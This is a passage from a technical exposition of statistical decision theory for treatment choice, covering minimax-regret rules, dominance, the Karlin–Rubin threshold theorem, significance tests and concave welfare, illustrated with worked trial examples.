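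Suppose the planner knows only that a works for between 40% and 60% of patients and b for between 30% and 90%, in any combination. Then Mₐ is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and M_b is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The minimax-regret planner gives b to 62.5% of the population, and the largest possible regret is about 0.19. A maximin planner compares only the lower ends of the ranges and gives everyone a.

Manski (2005) proved that the minimax-regret rule always splits the population when there are two treatments, no data, and each treatment is strictly better in some state. The proof also covers welfare that is any increasing function of the success rate. As the share z assigned to treatment b rises from 0 to 1, the largest regret over states where a is better rises steadily from zero, and the largest regret over states where b is better falls steadily to zero. If both are continuous in z, they cross exactly once, strictly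 between 0 and 1, and the crossing is the minimax-regret share. The curvature of welfare affects only where they cross. *Diversified Treatment Under Ambiguity* (Manski 2009) uses results of this kind to argue more broadly for diversification as a response to ambiguity.

With success rates as the measure of welfare, the formulas depend only on the most extreme possible losses. If the planner in the running example decides that the new treatment might work for everyone in the good state instead of for 90%, the share assigned to the new treatment rises from 50% to about 56%, however far-fetched that possibility is. The planner doesn't have to state probabilities but does have to decide which states are possible. Bayesians can fairly say that part of the disagreement over priors has become a disagreement over which states to include.

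### Dependence on the other options

A planner's minimax-regret choice can also depend on a treatment that nobody receives. Add a third treatment to the running example, with a success rate of 0 in the bad state and 0.95 in the good one. The best achievable rate in the good state rises from 0.9 to 0.95, so every split between the standard and new treatments has 0.05 more regret in that state. Regret is now equal in the two states when 0.4z = 0.45 − 0.4z, so the planner gives the new treatment to 56.25% of the population instead of 50%. The planner gives no one the third treatment because its larger loss in the bad state outweighs its slightly larger gain in the good one.

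Herman Chernoff objected to this in 1954. He thought that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others, a principle known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) adds a related problem, which is that comparing options two at a time by maximum regret can produce cyclic preferences. The same work notes that if some existing option is at least as good as a new one in each state, adding the new one cannot change the decision unless the planner selects it. This limit does not apply to the third treatment above because that treatment is the best of the three in the good state.

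Manski answers that a planner wants to do well in the choice at hand, and that consistency with hypothetical choices among other options has no value in itself. *Econometrics For Decision Making* also points out that dependence on other options does not lead the planner to a dominated rule. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Chernoff's examples show that welfare is wasted. In practice, though, the planner must still decide which treatments count as available, and including a drug that awaits approval can change the shares of the drugs already in use.

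### Two states: equal regret rules out dominance

Whether a minimax-regret rule can be dominated depends on the number of states and on whether the planner may split the population between treatments. With two states and splitting allowed, it cannot be dominated, with or without trial data.

A minimax-regret rule z must have the same mean regret in the bad state and the good state. Suppose instead that its mean regret is x in the bad state and y in the good state, with x larger than y. "Never treat" has zero regret in the bad state and some regret Y in the good one. The planner can move z towards "never treat" by cutting the share treated after every trial result by a small fraction ε. Mean regret becomes (1 − ε)x in the bad state and (1 − ε)y + εY in the good state. If ε is small enough, both are below x, so the new rule has a smaller maximum regret than z, which contradicts the choice of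 z. If y is larger than x, the same argument works by moving towards "always treat".

Suppose that another rule z′ dominates z. The maximum regret of z′ is no higher than that of z, so z′ is also a minimax-regret rule, and by the argument just given its regret is also equal in the two states. Since z′ is strictly better than z in one state, it must be strictly better in both. Its maximum regret is then lower than that of z, which is impossible.

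In the running example, the minimax-regret rule without a trial has regret (0.2, 0.2). With the one-patient trial, the minimax-regret rule is "treat after a success", which has regret (0.04, 0.04). Both points lie on the diagonal of the graph, as the proof requires. The proof still works with more than two treatments if the planner moves towards whichever treatment is best in the state with the higher regret.

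### When the planner cannot split

The proof fails if the planner must give everyone the same treatment, because the planner then cannot make the small adjustment. Suppose a hospital must choose one of four treatments, d, e, f and g, and there are two possible states. Regret, in percentage points of the success rate, is (0, 5) for d, (5, 0) for e, (3, 3) for f and (3, 1) for g. Maximum regret is 5 for d and e and 3 for f and g. Treatments f and g therefore both minimize maximum regret, but f is dominated because g does as well in the first state and better in the second.

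The criterion does not distinguish f from g because it uses only each treatment's largest regret, which is 3 for both. If the hospital can split its patients between treatments, f is no longer a minimax-regret choice. Giving d to two sevenths of the patients and g to the rest makes regret about 2.1 points in each state, which is the lowest maximum the hospital can achieve. A hospital that must treat everyone alike could reach the same mean regret by drawing lots once for all its patients, choosing d with probability 2/7 and g with probability 5/7.

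### Three states and a third treatment

With three or more states, allowing splits does not guarantee that a minimax-regret rule is undominated. A third treatment can also make a singleton rule, which gives everyone the same treatment, minimax-regret, as Manski showed in 2005. If a new x-pox treatment, c, saves half of those who receive it under either hypothesis, giving everyone c has the same result in each state as splitting the population evenly between a and b. Both rules are then minimax-regret, and neither dominates the other.

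A third possible state breaks the tie. Suppose the virus may instead be a mild strain, which a and b cure in all patients but c cures in only 70%.

| Allocation | Survival rate (A, B, mild strain) | Regret (A, B, mild strain) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone a | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Everyone b | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Everyone c | 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 |
| Half a, half b | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

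For each of the three treatments, regret under A and regret under B add up to 1. The same is true of any split, so no allocation can have a maximum regret below 0.5. "Everyone c" reaches this minimum and is therefore a minimax-regret rule. The even split between a and b reaches it too, and saves an extra 30% of the population if the strain is mild. The even split therefore dominates "everyone c", even though the planner could choose any split.

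Every allocation that gives equal shares to a and b and the remainder to c has a maximum regret of 0.5. Of these rules, only the one that gives nothing to c is undominated. Regret is never largest under the mild strain, so a planner who considers only maximum regret can ignore that state.

### Ties

Both failures involve a tie for the smallest maximum regret, and a minimax-regret rule can be dominated only when there is such a tie. If z′ dominates z, the maximum regret of z′ cannot exceed that of z, so if z is a minimax-regret rule, z′ is too. A unique minimax-regret rule is therefore undominated, whatever the number of states. Manski (2005) proves that the rule is unique when there are two treatments and no data, so the share given by the formulas is undominated even with many states. Ties can occur again when the planner has data that cannot settle which treatment is better.

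According to *Econometrics For Decision Making*, at least one of the tied rules is generally undominated. With finitely many states, the planner can find one by choosing the tied rule with the lowest average regret under a prior that gives every state positive weight. Any rule that dominated this one would also be tied and would have lower average regret, which is impossible. In the x-pox example, any positive weight on the mild strain leads to the even split between a and b. The prior affects only the choice among tied rules, so planners with different priors still accept the same maximum regret.

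Ties can also be much more extensive than in these examples. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov, 2023) studies planners who care about a quantile of patients' outcomes, such as the median, instead of the average. Suppose that the standard treatment succeeds in 51% of patients and the new one in none. If everyone gets the standard treatment, the median outcome is a success. Giving half the patients the new treatment cuts the success rate to 25.5%, so the median becomes a failure and regret is 1, the highest possible value. A smaller share of new treatment has the same effect if the standard treatment's success rate is close enough to one half. A planner who never uses the new treatment has regret of 1 in a state where only the new treatment works. Every rule therefore has the same maximum regret. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov prove that this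 remains true when the planner has trial data on both treatments, so the minimax-regret criterion excludes no rule.

They warn that a minimax-regret rule that is not unique may be inadmissible. When the planner already knows the relevant quantile for the standard treatment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it is above one half, "never treat" is the only minimax-regret rule and is undominated. When the known quantile is below one half, "always treat" is a minimax-regret rule, but they have not determined whether it is undominated. They leave the same question open for "always treat half" when the known quantile is exactly one half.

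## With trial data and mean welfare, threshold rules suffice

Without data, a minimax-regret planner splits the population between treatments, and no other allocation dominates that choice. With trial data, if each patient either recovers or does not and the planner scores rules by average welfare, other rules dominate nearly every fractional rule. The planner can discard those fractional rules without stating a prior or choosing between the Bayesian and minimax-regret criteria, because the comparison holds in every state. Only the threshold rules remain, and to pick one the planner needs little more than a cut-off.

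### The Karlin–Rubin theorem

Suppose N patients in the trial take the new treatment and n of them recover. A treatment rule sets the share of the population to treat for each possible n from 0 to N. Under a threshold rule with cut-off k, the planner treats no one if n is below k, everyone if n is above k, and any chosen share λ if n equals k.

Karlin and Rubin (1956) proved a general theorem in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, which Manski and Tetenov apply to the planner's problem. Manski and Tetenov assume that the new treatment's possible success rates exclude 0 and 1 and include at least one below the standard treatment's rate α and at least one above it. Then no rule dominates a threshold rule, and every other rule is dominated by some threshold rule.

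For a trial with 100 patients, a treatment rule is generally a list of 101 shares, but a single number describes a threshold rule. Manski and Tetenov use k + (1 − λ), which rises from 0 for "always treat" to N + 1 for "never treat". In the one-patient trial, this number runs from 0 to 2 and traces the two lower edges of the diamond, with "treat after a success" at 1.

The theorem excludes some rules that look sensible. A cautious planner might treat a share of the population equal to the trial's success rate. With one trial patient, this is the same as "treat after a success". With two, the shares are 0, 1/2 and 1, which is still a threshold rule because the planner splits the population only when exactly one patient recovers. With three, the shares are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the planner splits the population after two different results, and the theorem implies that some threshold rule dominates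 this one.

The matching rule's mean regret does not fall as the trial grows, because the average share of the population that gets the new treatment over repeated samples always equals the treatment's true success rate. In the running example, the official gives the wrong treatment to 10% of the population on average, so mean regret is 0.04 in either state even after a trial with a thousand patients. Treating everyone if at least two of three patients recover, and no one otherwise, gives mean regret of 0.011 in either state.

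### Moving treatment from low results to high ones

The theorem depends on the data having a monotone likelihood ratio. For any two possible success rates of the new treatment, the likelihood ratio is the probability of a trial result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one. It is monotone if it always rises with the number of successes, so that more successes always count in favour of the higher rate. For yes-or-no outcomes, each extra success multiplies the ratio by the same factor, which is greater than 1. With rates of 0.9 and 0.1 that factor is 81, so in a two-patient trial the ratio is 1/81 after no successes, 1 after one success and 81 after two.

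Now consider a rule under which the planner treats some people after a low result n and fewer than everyone after a higher result m. Write p(n; β) for the probability of n successes when the new treatment's rate is β. The planner lowers the share treated after n by a small amount ε/p(n; α) and raises the share treated after m by ε/p(m; α). If the new treatment is exactly as good as the standard one, the two changes cancel on average. If its rate is β, the average share treated changes by

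ε × [p(m; β)/p(m; α) − p(n; β)/p(n; α)].

When β is above α, the monotone likelihood ratio makes the first fraction larger than the second, so more people get the new treatment. When β is below α, the second fraction is larger and fewer people get it. The change therefore raises expected welfare in every state except β = α, where the treatment choice doesn't matter.

With three patients and α = 0.5, one success and two successes are equally likely when the treatments are equally good. The official who matches shares to success rates can therefore turn the matching rule into the majority rule by cutting the share treated after one success from 1/3 to 0 and raising the share treated after two successes from 2/3 to 1.

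A planner can repeat such changes until no pair of results allows another, and by then the planner treats no one below some result and everyone above it. Every rule outside the class is therefore dominated by some threshold rule. No threshold rule is itself dominated. Of two different threshold rules, one gives the new treatment to at least as many people after every result, and to more people after some result. That rule does better when the new treatment is better and worse when the new treatment is worse, so neither dominates the other. A rule outside the class cannot dominate a threshold rule either, because some other threshold rule would dominate both, and no threshold rule dominates another. The argument needs every trial result to have positive probability in every state, so it fails in the earlier example with a success rate of 0.

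Normal and Poisson data also have monotone likelihood ratios, so the theorem applies beyond binary outcomes, but Manski warns that the property is restrictive once outcomes can take more than two values. A drug that cures some patients and harms others can have the same average effect as a mild, harmless one, so there may be no single ordering of trial results that favours the better drug. The theorem can also fail for binary outcomes if welfare is a strongly curved function of the success rate, if the planner evaluates rules by a nonlinear function of regret, as Kitagawa and colleagues do, or if the data cannot determine which treatment is better.

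Part of the result also holds for other measures of loss. *A Complete Class Theorem for Strict Monotone Likelihood Ratio With Applications* (1976) covers losses that grow as the action moves away from the best one. If a rule's action falls as the evidence rises, such as treating fewer people after more successes, the theorem gives a single replacement that does strictly better under all such losses. Planners who disagree about how to measure loss can therefore still agree to drop the original rule.

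### From no data to one patient

On the graph, every split was undominated without a trial, but with one trial patient, any rule that split the population after both results was dominated. The theorem covers both cases if we count "no data" as a trial with a single possible result, since an undominated rule can split the population after at most one result.

In the running example, one trial patient is enough to move a minimax-regret planner from an even split to an all-or-nothing choice. Manski called the difference "intriguing" and offered two readings. One is that even a very small trial changes the nature of the planner's decision. The other is that averaging regret over repeated samples is a less obvious extension of the minimax-regret idea than it seems.

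An example with a nearly uninformative trial helps to choose between these readings. Suppose that the new treatment's rate is 0.49 in the bad state and 0.51 in the good one, with α still 0.5. "Always treat half" has a mean regret of 0.005 in each state, and "treat after a success" has 0.0049 in each, so the second rule dominates. The planner then gives up an even split for an all-or-nothing choice to reduce mean regret by 2%.

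In this example, following the trial patient's outcome picks the better treatment only slightly more often than a coin toss. Mean regret ranks a coin-flip rule equal to an even split, so the planner was already indifferent between the two before the trial. The planner's mean regret therefore changes smoothly as the data improve, and only the split disappears suddenly. This supports the second reading, because a planner who cared about the difference between a certain small loss and a gamble on a larger one would not give up the split for so small an improvement. The first reading is more persuasive in the original example, where data from one patient cut mean regret from 0.2 to 0.04.

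### The minimax-regret cut-off

The theorem also makes the minimax-regret rule easier to find. Raising the cut-off gives the new treatment to fewer people after some result and to no more people after any other. This lowers the largest regret over states where the new treatment is worse and raises the largest regret over states where it is better. Manski and Tetenov show that both change continuously, so they are equal at exactly one cut-off, and the rule with that cut-off minimizes maximum regret. This rule is undominated because it is a threshold rule. The same argument gives the best share without data, with the share in place of the cut-off.

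In the earlier variation, where the standard treatment works for 70% of patients, a planner without data has regret of 0.15 in each state. With one trial patient, the planner gives the new treatment to no one after a failure and to five sixths of the population after a success, which lowers mean regret to 0.05 in each state. If the planner instead treated everyone after a success, mean regret would be 0.06 in the bad state and 0.02 in the good one. The planner still splits the population to balance the two possible errors, but only when the trial result is at the cut-off.

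Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, studied trials that compare two treatments when the planner knows neither success rate. If outcomes are binary and equal numbers of patients take each treatment, the exact minimax-regret rule is the empirical success rule, which chooses the treatment with the higher success rate in the trial and gives each an even chance after a tie.

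The two rules can differ if a coin toss assigns each patient to a treatment, because the groups may be unequal in size. *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data* (Stoye 2007) gives the rule for this design. The planner adds the new treatment's successes to the old one's failures, subtracts the new treatment's failures and the old one's successes, and chooses the new treatment if the total is positive. If 2 of 3 patients recover on the new treatment and 6 of 10 on the old one, the total is 2 + 4 − 1 − 6 = −1, so the planner chooses the old treatment even though the new one has the higher success rate.

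Stoye finds such rules by analysing a game in which an imaginary opponent picks the state that gives the planner the most regret. As Guggenberger and colleagues explain, the opponent faces a trade-off because a larger gap between the treatments makes each mistake worse but also makes it easier for the planner to see which treatment is better. With one patient, α = 0.5 and any rate possible for the new treatment, the opponent does best with a rate of 0.75 or 0.25. The gap is then 0.25, the planner chooses wrongly a quarter of the time, and mean regret is 0.0625.

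A second patient does not lower maximum regret. The planner treats no one after two failures, half the population after one success and everyone after two, so in every state the average share treated is the same as with one patient. A third patient reduces maximum regret to about 0.044. Stoye reports the same pattern for trials of both treatments, where maximum regret falls only with every other observation.

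For outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, such as a recovery score, Stoye uses a technique of Karl Schlag's. The planner replaces each score with the toss of a coin whose chance of showing "success" equals the score, and then applies the rule for binary outcomes. The resulting rule discards detail but still minimizes maximum regret. Averaging over the tosses instead of making them gives a fractional rule that has the same mean regret and splits people between treatments after many different results. The Karlin–Rubin theorem does not exclude this rule, because arbitrary scores need not have a monotone likelihood ratio.

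In large trials the exact calculations become unnecessary. Hirano and Porter (2006), in *Asymptotics for Statistical Treatment Rules*, let the sample size N grow while the gap between the treatments shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so that the better treatment stays hard to identify. In the limit, the planner must decide from a single normally distributed observation whether its mean is above zero. Normal data have a monotone likelihood ratio, so Karlin and Rubin's theorem reduces the search to cut-offs, and the best cut-off for minimax regret is zero. The planner should therefore adopt the new treatment whenever an efficient estimate of its advantage is positive. Hirano and Porter also show that acting on a noisier estimate is never better in the limit, whatever the true gap, much as Wald's experimenter should prefer the mean to the median.

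This result and Stoye's depend on data that would reveal the better treatment given a large enough sample. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) notes that in some problems of this kind, minimax-regret rules are essentially unique and need no randomization, but that this can fail under partial identification.

### Significance tests as treatment rules

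Medical researchers and drug regulators rarely choose a cut-off in this way. They usually test the hypothesis that the new treatment is no better than the standard one, and adopt the new treatment only if a result at least as good as the one observed would have at most a 5% chance of occurring if the two were equally good. For binary outcomes this is a threshold rule with a high cut-off, so by the Karlin–Rubin theorem no rule dominates it.

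Suppose 13 patients take the new treatment and the standard treatment works for half of all patients. The test requires at least 10 successes, which would happen 4.6% of the time if the treatments were equally good. If the new treatment could have any success rate, the minimax-regret rule requires only 7.

| Rule | Successes needed out of 13 | Mean regret if the new rate is 0.4 | Mean regret if the new rate is 0.7 | Largest mean regret |
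|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 7 | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.023 |
| 5% test | 10 | 0.001 | 0.116 | 0.116 |

When the new treatment is worse, the test has lower regret than the minimax-regret rule, but by at most about 0.02. When the new treatment is better, the test's regret can be about 0.1 higher.

Manski and Tetenov made this comparison for every sample size from 1 to 100, with standard success rates of 0.25 and 0.75. They measured welfare first by the success rate and then by its logarithm, which curves mildly enough that the undominated rules are still exactly the threshold rules. In samples above ten, the test's maximum regret was typically about five times that of the minimax-regret rule. They also found that the plug-in rule, which adopts the new treatment whenever its success rate in the trial exceeds α, had maximum regret close to the minimum. A planner who cannot compute the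 minimax-regret rule therefore loses little by using the plug-in rule instead.

Each rule's maximum regret shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N. For the test and the plug-in rule, it also rose and fell in small jumps as N changed, because their cut-offs must be whole numbers. The minimax-regret planner avoids these jumps by adjusting the share treated at the cut-off, the only place where fractional treatment is still useful under the theorem.

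Under the normal approximation, the largest mean regret is 0.17 standard errors of the estimated advantage if the planner requires a positive estimate and 0.84 if the planner requires one that passes the 5% test. Both amounts shrink in proportion to the standard error as the trial grows, so the ratio stays near five. A larger trial therefore reduces the regret from using the test, but not relative to the best rule.

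Admissibility is therefore a weak recommendation. Manski and Tetenov call it "only a necessary condition for a treatment rule to be attractive". In the 13-patient trial, using the new treatment only after 13 successes out of 13 is also undominated, with a maximum regret of about 0.31. So is never using it, whatever the trial result, with a maximum regret of 0.5. The theorem rules out every rule that uses the trial result inefficiently, but the planner still has to decide how much evidence to require.

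A defender of tests can answer that adopting a harmful treatment is worse than missing a good one. *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria* (Tetenov, 2012) weights the two kinds of regret differently and derives exact rules for small samples. A moderate preference for the standard treatment raises the cut-off only a little. With a normally distributed estimate, the 5% test is the best rule only if the planner counts regret from wrongly adopting the new treatment about 102 times as heavily as regret from wrongly rejecting it. Some planners may accept that weighting for a treatment with rare but terrible side effects, but few would defend it as a default for all of medicine.

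Manski gives a recent example of the convention in practice. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a Chinese trial compared standard care with standard care plus two antiviral drugs, lopinavir and ritonavir. After 28 days, 19 of the 99 patients on the drugs had died, against 25 of the 100 others. The researchers concluded that the drugs had no benefit because the difference was not statistically significant, and US treatment guidelines cited the lack of significance. A planner who followed the empirical success rule would have used the drugs. Manski argues that there was little reason to favour standard care when doctors were still working out what it should be. A much larger British trial later found that the drugs did not reduce deaths, so the planner would have gained nothing in this case, but one trial cannot show which rule does better on average.

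The choice of rule also affects how large a trial needs to be. The MSLT-II melanoma trial enrolled 1,939 patients to compare removing lymph nodes with monitoring them. Its designers accepted a 17% chance of missing a 5-percentage-point difference in survival, which Manski and Tetenov translate into an acceptable regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. They calculated that 488 patients would have been enough to keep mean regret below that level in every state, even after counting the harm from lymphedema, a swelling that the surgery can cause.

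## Curved welfare: when a risk-averse planner should split the population

The case for threshold rules depends on measuring welfare by the share of patients who recover. On that measure, raising the success rate from 10% to 12% is worth as much as raising it from 88% to 90%. A planner who thinks the first improvement matters more needs another measure. In 2007, Manski and Tetenov proposed measuring welfare by f(s), where s is the success rate in the whole population and f is increasing and concave, so that each extra point of success adds less welfare than the one before.

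They knew of no earlier work on treatment choice with trial data that had done this. Other researchers had set welfare equal to s without comment. Most still do, according to *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (Burgh and Melo, 2026). That paper studies a different kind of risk aversion, which concerns how welfare is spread across people.

Regret now means f of the best achievable success rate minus f of the rate obtained. The first term still depends only on the state, so it cancels as before, and one rule dominates another in mean regret exactly when it does so in expected welfare. (Curving regret itself while leaving welfare straight, as Kitagawa and colleagues do, is a different method, and the two agree only when both functions are straight lines.)

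### What the curve expresses

An even split and a single coin toss for everybody have the same expected success rate, but any strictly concave f favours the split, by an amount that depends on the shape of f. In the bad state of the running example, the split gives a certain success rate of 30%. The coin toss is only as good as a certain rate of about 22% if welfare is log s, and about 14% if welfare is −1/s².

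When each patient either recovers or does not, the sum of their utilities is linear in the success rate, however risk-averse they are. A planner with a concave f must therefore believe that a very low success rate is worse for society than the sum of the individual failures. Manski thinks this about x-pox, the invented pandemic in which the logarithm led a Bayesian to split the population. He would want welfare to fall without limit as survival approaches zero, and suggests log s, −1/s² or −exp(1/s), but is not sure which he would use.

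Manski and Tetenov also see signs of strong risk aversion in medicine, such as the maxim "First, do no harm" and the US drug regulator's demand for "substantial evidence of effect". These examples support a concave f less than they seem to, because both favour the established treatment simply because it is established, whereas a concave f penalizes a low success rate whichever treatment causes it.

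### More successes should still mean more treatment

One part of the earlier theory holds for any amount of curvature. A rule is monotone if the share of the population that gets the new treatment never falls as the number of trial successes rises. Manski and Tetenov prove that for every non-monotone rule, some monotone rule does at least as well in every state. If f is strictly increasing, the monotone rule also does strictly better in some state, so the non-monotone rule is dominated.

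The proof starts with two trial results where the planner treats more people after the worse one, and replaces both shares with their average, weighted by the probabilities of the two results when the treatments are equally good. The planner then treats fewer people after the worse result and more after the better one. Under the monotone likelihood ratio property, this raises the expected success rate in every state where the treatments differ. Averaging also makes the success rate less variable, which raises expected welfare when f is concave.

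With α = 0.5, the rule "treat after a failure" treats half the population on average when the treatments are equally good, because success and failure are then equally likely. If welfare is −1/s², replacing this rule with "always treat half" raises expected welfare from −90.4 to −11.1 in the bad state and from −3.72 to −2.04 in the good one.

Manski and Tetenov extended the result in 2023 to any planner who prefers one rule to another when it is at least as likely to reach every level of welfare. Their version requires continuous data with a monotone likelihood ratio. They prove it by sorting the original rule's shares into increasing order instead of averaging them. The same argument shows that when a drug's benefit per unit is uncertain, a better test result should lead to a higher dose.

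Monotone rules are a large class, though, and some are dominated when welfare is linear. The official who set the share treated equal to the trial's success rate used a monotone rule, and a threshold rule dominated it.

### How much curvature threshold rules can bear

To narrow the class, Manski and Tetenov restrict how quickly the slope of f can fall. Write g(s) for that slope, the value of a small further rise in the success rate. The odds of success at rate s are s/(1 − s), and each extra success in the trial multiplies the likelihood ratio between two possible rates by the ratio of their odds. The threshold rules are still exactly the undominated rules if f is strictly concave and the product

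[s/(1 − s)] × g(s)

never falls as s rises. Roughly, an extra success must strengthen the evidence faster than a higher success rate lowers the value of acting on it.

The logarithm passes because its slope is 1/s, and multiplying that by s/(1 − s) gives 1/(1 − s), which always rises with s. The function log s − s only just passes, because its product equals 1 everywhere. The function −1/s² fails, because its slope is 2/s³ and its product is 2/[s²(1 − s)], which falls until s reaches two thirds.

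A planner whose welfare function fails the test may still be able to rule out splitting the population after most trial results. If the product never falls once the odds are raised to some whole-number power M, then every undominated rule splits the population at no more than M success counts, all consecutive. Threshold rules are the case M = 1. For −1/s², M = 3 is enough because the powers of s cancel, leaving 2/(1 − s)³. In a trial with 100 patients, this planner has reason to split the population after at most three of the 101 possible results.

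### A threshold rule that is dominated

With strong curvature some threshold rules drop out of the undominated set. Manski and Tetenov prove this for two states, one with a success rate β_L below α and the other with a rate β_H above it. They start from a threshold rule that treats no one when the number of successes is at or below a cut-off and everyone when it is above. The rival is softer: it treats a share v at or below the cut-off and a larger share w above it, with both shares strictly between 0 and 1. Let d_L and d_H be the probabilities that the result exceeds the cut-off in the bad and the good state. The rival is better in both states if

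(1 − d_L) × v × g(α − (α − β_L)v) < d_L × (1 − w) × g(α − (α − β_L)w)

and

(1 − d_H) × v × g(α + (β_H − α)v) > d_H × (1 − w) × g(α + (β_H − α)w).

Each side is the product of the probability of a set of results, the change in the share treated, and the value of a small change in the success rate at that point. In the bad state, treating some people after poor results does harm (the left side) and holding some back after good results helps (the right side). In the good state, these effects reverse.

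The running example meets both conditions with welfare of −1/s², v = 0.2 and w = 0.95. The left and right sides are 4.9 and 5.8 in the bad state, and 0.21 and 0.13 in the good state. The table compares the two rules under three measures of welfare. The figures were calculated for this example and do not come from Manski and Tetenov.

| Rule | Expected success rate (bad, good) | Expected log s (bad, good) | Expected −1/s² (bad, good) |
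|---|---|---|---|
| Treat after a success | 0.46, 0.86 | −0.854, −0.164 | −13.60, −1.51 |
| Treat 20% after a failure, 95% after a success | 0.39, 0.85 | −0.993, −0.170 | −12.05, −1.46 |

The first rule dominates the second if welfare is the success rate s or its logarithm, but the second dominates the first if welfare is −1/s². So two planners who agree about the states and the trial, and who both reject dominated rules, can each reject the rule the other prefers.

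The reversal comes from the one trial in ten that misleads the planner in the bad state. Everyone then gets the new treatment, the success rate is 10%, and welfare is −100. This outcome accounts for 10 of the 13.6 points lost on average in the bad state. Holding back 5% of the population raises the success rate to 12% and welfare to −69.4. In the good state, it lowers the success rate from 90% to 88% and welfare by less than 0.06.

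Leaving some people untreated after a success does not by itself dominate "treat after a success", because it does slightly worse in the good state. Also treating 20% after a failure makes up for that loss. In the good state, where a failure is misleading, this raises the success rate from 50% to 58%. In the bad state it lowers the rate from 50% to 42%, but that harm is smaller than the gain from leaving some people untreated after a success.

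So the planner improves on the threshold rule by treating fewer people after a high trial result and more after a low one, the opposite of the exchange behind the Karlin–Rubin theorem. This works only if f is curved enough to outweigh the evidence from the trial. In the example, the odds in favour of the good state are 81 times higher after a success than after a failure. Small moves away from "treat after a success" therefore improve welfare in both states only if the slope of f at a success rate of 10% is more than 81 times its slope at 90%. For log s the ratio is 9, for −1/s it is exactly 81, and for −1/s² it is 729.

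When welfare is −1/s², most threshold rules near "treat after a success" are dominated too. These include rules that treat no one after a failure and more than about 78% after a success, and rules that treat everyone after a success and fewer than about 44% after a failure. "Never treat" and "always treat" remain undominated because each is the only best rule in one of the states.

### When a Bayesian splits the population

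When welfare is linear, a Bayesian planner splits the population only if the two treatments' expected success rates are tied. Manski and Tetenov analyze the case where f is strictly concave. For the planner to use the new treatment at all, its expected success rate, given the trial result, must still exceed α. This is because a smooth curve is almost straight over a small range, so when only a very small share of the population gets the new treatment, risk hardly matters and the treatment with the higher expected success rate is better.

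The planner stops short of treating everyone if the expected welfare of doing so is below f(α), the welfare from using only the standard treatment. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For two states and log welfare, Manski gives the exact share:

z = α(E − α) / [(α − β_L)(β_H − α)],

where E is the expected success rate of the new treatment. If the formula gives more than 1, the planner treats everyone. In the example, a planner who gives the good state a prior probability of 0.4 has E = 0.79 after a success and treats 89% of the population, although treating everyone would still be better than treating no one.

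Such a rule splits the population after only one of the two results, as the theory requires for log welfare. Stronger curvature can produce a split after both. A planner with welfare of −1/s² and a prior probability of 0.95 on the good state treats 15% of the population after a failure and 87% after a success. This is not a threshold rule, but it is undominated because a strictly concave f makes the Bayes rule unique.

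Curvature also weakens one of the better arguments for Bayesian planning, that planners who disagree about the prior can still agree on the rule. When welfare was the success rate, two officials who put the chance of the good state at 20% and 80% adopted the same rule. If welfare is −1/s², both still treat no one after a failure, but after a success the first treats 17% of the population and the second treats 67%.

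### Minimax regret with curved welfare

Curving welfare lowers the share of the population that a minimax-regret planner without data gives the new treatment. In the running example, the share is 50% when welfare is the success rate, 36% when it is logarithmic (by Manski's formula for the two-state problem), and about 20% when it is −1/s². After a success in the one-patient trial, the shares are 100%, 86% and 55%, respectively. After a failure, the planner gives no one the new treatment in any of the three cases.

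Manski is reluctant to call this risk aversion. In Bayesian planning, a concave f makes the planner prefer gambles with a smaller spread. Minimax regret puts no probabilities on the states, so the planner faces no gamble over them. There, a concave f makes shortfalls at low success rates count for more.

The effect can be extreme when the planner cannot rule out success rates arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose welfare is −1/s² and the planner treats everyone after one success among N patients. If the true rate β is tiny, the chance of exactly one success is about Nβ and the welfare lost is about 1/β², so mean regret is about N/β, which grows without limit as β approaches zero. "Never treat" has a maximum regret of only 3 when α = 0.5. A minimax-regret planner therefore never treats everyone after a single success, whatever the trial's size. Manski and Tetenov prove more generally that, for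 welfare of −1/s^K with K above 1, the planner never treats everyone after fewer than K successes.

With f(s) = −exp(1/s), another of Manski's candidates for x-pox, no number of successes is enough to justify giving everyone the new treatment. Suppose a thousand patients take it and all recover. If its true success rate were one in ten thousand, the chance of that result would be 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰, but the welfare lost by treating everyone would be around 10⁴³⁴³, so this result alone would add around 10³⁴³ to mean regret. The planner must therefore keep some people on the standard treatment to guard against a possibility that no reasonable reader of the trial would take seriously. This is a stronger argument against combining an unbounded f with a worst-case criterion than for splitting the population. If the planner sets a lower limit above zero on the new treatment's success rate, however small,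 the possible loss is finite and the result no longer holds.

### How much curvature is reasonable

Manski and Tetenov conclude that the effect of concave welfare depends heavily on its degree of curvature, and that concavity alone matters little. The cut-offs of their minimax-regret rules were nearly the same for log welfare as for the success rate itself, and remained close for standard success rates as low as 0.01. They do not claim that risk aversion as such should change medical practice.

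They decline to say how curved welfare should be, because the answer is "necessarily context specific". A planner can partly settle the question by asking which gambles are acceptable. A planner whose welfare is −1/s², where s is the success rate, would prefer a certain success rate of 15% to an even chance of 10% or 50%. That preference is defensible in a pandemic that might leave hardly anyone alive. It is much harder to defend for a skin cream or a blood-pressure pill, where a failure usually means that the patient goes back for a different prescription, so in those cases the planner can keep to threshold rules.

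## Nonlinear regret: fractional rules that dominate singleton rules

Applying a nonlinear function to welfare rules out threshold rules only when the function is steep. Kitagawa and colleagues instead apply a nonlinear function to regret. In that case, if there are two possible states and the trial can mislead the planner in either one, a fractional rule dominates "treat after a success" for any trial size.

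### Squaring regret before averaging it

Their general criterion averages g(r) over repeated samples in a given state, where r is regret and g is an increasing function. They concentrate on g(r) = r², which gives mean square regret. The average of a squared quantity is the square of its average plus its variance, so

mean square regret = (mean regret)² + variance of regret.

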